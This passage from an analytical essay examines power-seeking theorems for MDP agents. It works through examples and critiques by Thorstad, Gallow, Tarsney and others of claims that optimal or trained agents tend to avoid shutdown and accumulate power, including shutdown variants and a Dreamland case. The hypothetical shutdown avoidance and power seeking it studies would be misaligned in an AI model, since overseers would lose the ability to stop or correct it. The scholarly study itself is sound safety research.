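Although the two agents' reward functions are independent, Harris and simonsdsuo find that states with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other. For example, at γ = 0.1 and with H in the same cell, H has a POWER of 0.680 when A is in one corridor cell and 0.653 when A is at a junction. They then repeat the measurements with the agents forbidden to occupy the same cell. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER across all joint positions.

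| γ | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The ban reduces the conflict for short-sighted agents but worsens it for far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both lose POWER when adjacent, because each restricts the other's next move, so they share an interest in keeping apart. With γ = 0.99, A has the most POWER when H is in a dead-end corridor and A is close enough to shut it in. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that signs of this blocking appear rather suddenly somewhere above γ = 0.9, though they don't show the data.

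Part of the conflict comes from how the simulations assign rewards. Each agent draws a separate reward for every joint position, so when A moves one cell, H faces an entirely new set of rewards. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell, and the agents could share cells, neither could affect the other and the correlation would be zero. The negative correlations in the first column therefore depend on the assumption that each agent's rewards vary with the other's position. Blocking doesn't require that assumption, since an agent shut in a corridor can't reach the other cells whatever its rewards depend on.

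The correlations also concern only POWER. Harris and simonsdsuo don't report how often an action is optimal, and the detour through O shows that this can't be inferred from POWER. They describe their conclusions as based on anecdotal examples chosen from hundreds of experiments, not on a systematic investigation.

They come closest to testing randomness in a remark about the first step. In early trials, H was less able to withstand A's later optimisation if A had followed a fixed deterministic policy while H was learning than if A had moved at random. A plausible explanation is that a policy learnt beside an unpredictable agent has to work reasonably well wherever that agent goes. The data from these trials are also unpublished, and the trials compared two kinds of training partner without measuring the effect of different levels of noise.

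Harris and simonsdsuo report no runs in which an agent's own moves sometimes fail, and they don't suggest noisy moves as an extension. The sampling method would work unchanged in a maze with such moves. Restarts would be a useful check on the code, because their effect on optimal policies is known exactly. Slips that occur only in some corridors would be more informative, since in general no change in the discount rate can reproduce their effect.

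## Arguments over what the model shows about real agents

All the results so far hold inside an MDP with randomly drawn rewards. To apply them to a real agent, someone has to decide what counts as a state, which goals the agent might have, and whether training produces anything like an optimal agent. Critics have objected to each of these steps. (Calculations below without a named source are original.)

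### How many states is shutdown?

In his post *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes a critic who imagines a student who keeps a blog, which no one reads, about every action they take. If the state includes the text of the blog, two different histories never lead to the same state. The map of states becomes a tree in which every state offers the same number of actions, and the critic concludes that all states have equal POWER under IID reward.

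The Stop/Continue environment is small enough to check this. Suppose an agent at O can still write one of two letters in the blog, and each letter leads to its own terminal state. *Continue* still leads to H and then to A or B. Both first actions now lead to a state with a choice between two terminal states, so swapping O with H, and the two blog states with A and B, turns one branch into the other. *Continue* is therefore optimal with probability 1/2 at every γ and for every continuous X. Without the blog, the probability was 1/2 + γ/6 under uniform reward.

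The critic's claim about POWER is slightly wrong, because the equality holds only between states at the same depth. In the patient limit under uniform reward, POWER is 4/5 at Start, 2/3 at O and H, and 1/2 at the four terminal states. Equality at each depth is still enough to remove the tendency. POWER would be equal at every state in a tree that never ends, but such a tree is not a finite MDP.

An uneven description can reverse the tendency. If the agent could write two letters after stopping, *Stop* would lead to four terminal states and *Continue* to two, so a very patient agent would stop for two thirds of goals.

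Turner writes that he used to accept this objection but now thinks it is wrong. A trained policy receives an encoded observation, such as a game screen, and outputs an encoded action. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action, the two encodings and the task's dynamics determine the MDP. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends on a final screen after a ghost kills the player. Turner argues that calling this ending "5 googolplex" different terminal states misdescribes the encoding, though he accepts that if the description were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

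He also pointed out to the critic that the log has to keep recording actions after the agent's destruction. A security camera wouldn't do this, because a destroyed robot can't affect what the camera sees. A goal that ignores the blog gives the same reward at O and at both states that follow it, which brings back the probability of 1/2 + γ/6, so the agent's behaviour changes only if its goals depend on the blog's contents.

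Another reader replied that someone still has to choose the encoding, and that with only three states for Pac-Man (the start, death, and living happily ever after), neither move would be favoured. Turner answered that the agent's architecture determines the encoding. That seems right for an agent that already exists, but the encoding determines only which goals are possible, not how likely each one is. For example, if the states are camera images, two images that differ in one pixel are different states, and IID reward gives them unrelated values.

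In a deterministic tree of this kind, any two first actions are interchangeable, so every tendency disappears. When transitions are random, two actions can offer equally many choices but differ in how reliable those choices are. Suppose a fair coin decides between A and B whatever the agent tries to do at H, and the blog records what it tried. Each attempt then leads to one of two equally likely terminal states, neither of which the other attempt can reach, while an agent that stops can reliably choose between two terminal states. Under uniform reward and in the patient limit, *Continue* is optimal with probability 49/120, or about 0.41. Without the blog, the same coin made the two actions equally likely to be optimal. Recording past actions has created a tendency to stop, even though *Continue* now leads to four terminal states and *Stop* to two.

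Chance also makes Turner's reply less complete. He mentions that the computer running Pac-Man could suffer a hardware failure or be hit by a gamma ray, but thinks these events aren't worth modelling over the time it takes to train a policy. That is reasonable for moderately patient agents, but in the patient limit even a tiny chance of escaping a terminal state can change which action is optimal for most goals, as an earlier example showed. The encoding doesn't determine which rare events the model should include.

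This dispute does not affect the theorems, which apply to whatever MDP one starts with. It is mostly about how to apply them, but it also matters for comparing deterministic and stochastic environments, because a complete record of past actions removes every tendency to favour some actions over others only if chance affects all the actions in the same way.

### Goals that people design or agents learn

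Designers don't build agents by drawing a separate random reward for each state. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) calls the theorems "designer-neutral" and objects that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make. A claim that choosing a good reward function is too difficult for them would need its own argument.

He distinguishes two readings of a claim about most rearrangements of a goal. The claim could describe how a particular agent will behave, but that agent maximises its own reward function, whatever the rearranged versions would favour. Or it could mean that the agent might easily have ended up with one of the rearranged goals. The second reading is more useful, but it depends on how designers and training shape goals, which the model leaves out.

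In his 2026 paper, Thorstad develops this into an objection he calls motivational inertness. He considers an agent in the eight-state environment of Turner and colleagues whose goal assigns a reward of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states on the left, 1 to each of two states on the right, and 0 elsewhere. The agent shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s creates a new goal that would make the agent go right, but this doesn't show that the agent was ever likely to have that goal.

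He compares this to a person who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. A crime is the best choice in 18 of the 24 ways to assign these values to the acts. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share without making the person more dangerous.

This is a strong objection to treating a share of rearrangements as the probability of a behaviour, but it does not show that learned goals will be safe. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with many keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks such errors become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. As part of his case, he reports that GPT-4o, by now an old model, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A chatbot's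 answer is weak evidence about what an agent would do, but the example supports his narrower point that a system can understand an instruction without taking it literally.

Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. The reasoning of Turner and colleagues implies that most goals would then favour entering Dreamland. If O in the Stop/Continue environment became eight such states, a very patient agent would continue for only one goal in five, down from two in three. Thorstad says that the threat would then have an easy fix. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the counting of states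 on which the original argument about shutdown relied.

Extra states in Dreamland matter only to the extent that their rewards vary independently. Suppose one state there has a uniformly drawn reward r and every other state has a reward between r and r + 0.01. A very patient agent continues with a probability between 0.657 and 0.667, even if Dreamland has a million states. The blog raised the same issue, but Turner's reply about encodings doesn't resolve it here, because Dreamland really would be part of the environment.

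Thorstad's last objection is that the theorems support the wrong premise. Arguments for existential risk need agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues show that agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown, but only conjecture that patient agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. An agent that wants to save the whales also does better with more POWER in their sense. Thorstad presents the model with deterministic actions, but none of his objections depends on this, since they concern how the theorems are applied rather than the proofs or the role of chance.

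Gallow instead accepts, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are random. Besides the bias towards leaving less to chance, he finds biases towards preserving present desires and keeping more choices for later. These are only biases, and he concludes that they give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that machine superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. Thorstad reports that Gallow also doubts that disempowering humans would keep an agent's options open, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

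When readers of his draft questioned the way he distributes desires, Gallow asked which distribution they would use instead to make sense of the claim. Defenders of the thesis have to answer that question too. One reader expected most random agents to seek control early. Gallow replied that there are two competing biases. An action that gives more choices later is part of more plans, which favours it, but those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the reader's example.

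The second bias can outweigh the first, as a small example shows. One action lets the agent choose between two certain outcomes, and another lets it choose among three fair coin tosses, each between two outcomes of its own. If rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the first action is optimal with probability of about 0.52. If the three tosses were replaced by certain outcomes, that probability would be 0.4.

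The objection to independent rewards also applies to the comparison between deterministic and stochastic environments, because averaging over a lottery's outcomes has less effect if they resemble each other and the agent values them similarly. In the earlier choice between two certain outcomes and a coin toss, with normally distributed rewards, the toss is optimal with probability 0.304 if its two outcomes have independent rewards, 0.320 if their rewards have a correlation of 0.5, and 1/3 if their rewards are always equal. Part of the difference that chance makes under IID reward therefore comes from the assumption of independence, and the difference may be smaller for an agent that gives similar outcomes similar values.

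### Predicting a choice without knowing the goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney asks how much we can predict about an agent's behaviour if we know almost nothing about its goal. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely a goal is, that no region of possible goals has probability zero, and that the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't assume that utilities are independent. An agent with a goal drawn this way chooses between two positions, each offering certain lotteries over final outcomes.

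Tarsney defines three strengths of instrumental convergence, each of which must hold for every distribution that meets his conditions. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1. He then proves how strong the convergence is for four ways in which one position can give more power than another.

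| The more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| All the other's lotteries and some more | Strict |
| All the other's lotteries, with room to shift probability in every direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and some more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to shift probability in every direction | Strict |

The third row resembles the copies in the work of Turner and colleagues. It gives only weak convergence, and Tarsney uses an example to show why. Going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first is a copy of the lottery from going up with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and the second is extra. The extra lottery improves going down only for agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1, and they would have gone down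 anyway. Agents that prefer 1 to 2 go up, so each choice is equally likely.

In an MDP, each action would also take the agent through a state specific to that action. Under continuous IID reward, the rewards at those two states make going down slightly more likely when γ is between 0 and 1, as Turner and colleagues' strict result requires. As γ approaches 1, the two actions become equally likely again.

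Many pairs of positions fit none of the four rows. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions can be both convergent, even in the weak sense, and strict wherever it puts one position above another. His counterexample works with three or more outcomes. With four outcomes, the agent in one position can rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. In the other position, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second, where it gets that outcome with probability 1/2 rather than 1/3.

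Assuming that reward is IID still doesn't settle the ranking. Call the four utilities, from lowest to highest, u₁ to u₄. Ruling out the worst outcome is better when u₂ + u₃ > u₁ + u₄. The probability of this is 1/2 under uniform reward, 19/30 (about 0.63) when the cumulative distribution is F(x) = x², and about 0.31 when it is F(x) = √x. When most rewards are high, avoiding the rare bad outcome usually matters more, and when most are low, getting the rare good one usually does.

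If Tarsney's decision trees contained no chance events, any two positions could be ranked by counting the final outcomes the agent can reach from each, and the agent would always be more likely to prefer the position with more. Chance makes this ranking incomplete because there is no neutral way to compare ruling out an outcome with making one more likely. In an MDP, discounting can cause the same problem without chance, since a plan that collects rewards in several states is also valued as a weighted average of those rewards.

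Chance can also add to power if the agent sees the result before it chooses. Tarsney notes that free information never removes a lottery from the available set, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. Suppose an agent has two actions, each with two possible outcomes, and a fair coin decides which outcome each action leads to. If all four outcomes are different and reward is uniform, an agent that must choose before the toss gets an average reward of 0.617, and one that sees the coin first gets 0.667. Gallow's bias against chance applies to uncertainty that remains when the agent has to act.

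Tarsney thinks his positive results are most predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no position has higher expected utility than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Large risks can therefore be worth taking to get it. For example, an agent that values three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, and expects each with equal probability, would accept up to a 50% risk of the worst one for the chance to choose freely among them. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be much less predictive in a world of many competing agents, where nobody comes close to absolute power and seeking it has drawbacks.

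He also distinguishes having power from taking it away from others. In a group of friends who would each accept anyone else's suggestion for pizza toppings, every friend has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Training narrows down an agent's goals but does not fully determine them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent learns one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. This partly answers the complaint about designer neutrality by giving training a role in the model. Thorstad still counts their result among those that show that agents tend to avoid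 shutdown, but not that they pursue power.

In a variant of the Stop/Continue environment, training has fixed the reward at O at 0.9, while A and B are new to the agent and have uniformly random rewards. A very patient agent then continues with probability 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, so training has largely succeeded in making it accept shutdown. But if *Continue* leads to a choice among 100 new states, the agent almost always continues, and stopping is optimal more than half the time only if the reward at O exceeds 0.993. If *Continue* instead leads to one of the 100 states at random, a reward of only 0.6 at O makes the agent stop more than 99.9% of the time.

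All this still assumes that the agent optimises whatever goal it has learned. Turner and Tadepalli speculated in 2022 that different reward settings would train different internal goals into a highly capable agent, so most settings would produce power-seeking agents. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they proved. He also finds it odd to assume that a basic reinforcement learning model can describe an agent clever enough to overpower humanity, since a network trained on a simple reward may develop much more complicated ways of thinking.

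Turner also came to have doubts, and in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) he argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training, and that a trained agent need not value reward. If so, the optimal policy for a reward function may be a poor guide to the policy that training with that function produces. He has since distanced himself from the 2021 paper on optimal policies but stands by the 2022 paper on retargetable decision-makers.

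This objection has less force against the later paper, whose argument needs only retargetability. Whether a particular training process is retargetable is an empirical question, and training DQN on *Montezuma's Revenge* does not seem to be. Turner's doubts do not affect the proofs or the comparison between deterministic and stochastic environments for optimal agents. For trained agents the comparison is more complicated, because chance during training also affects which goals and habits the agent learns, and an MDP with a fixed reward function does not represent training.
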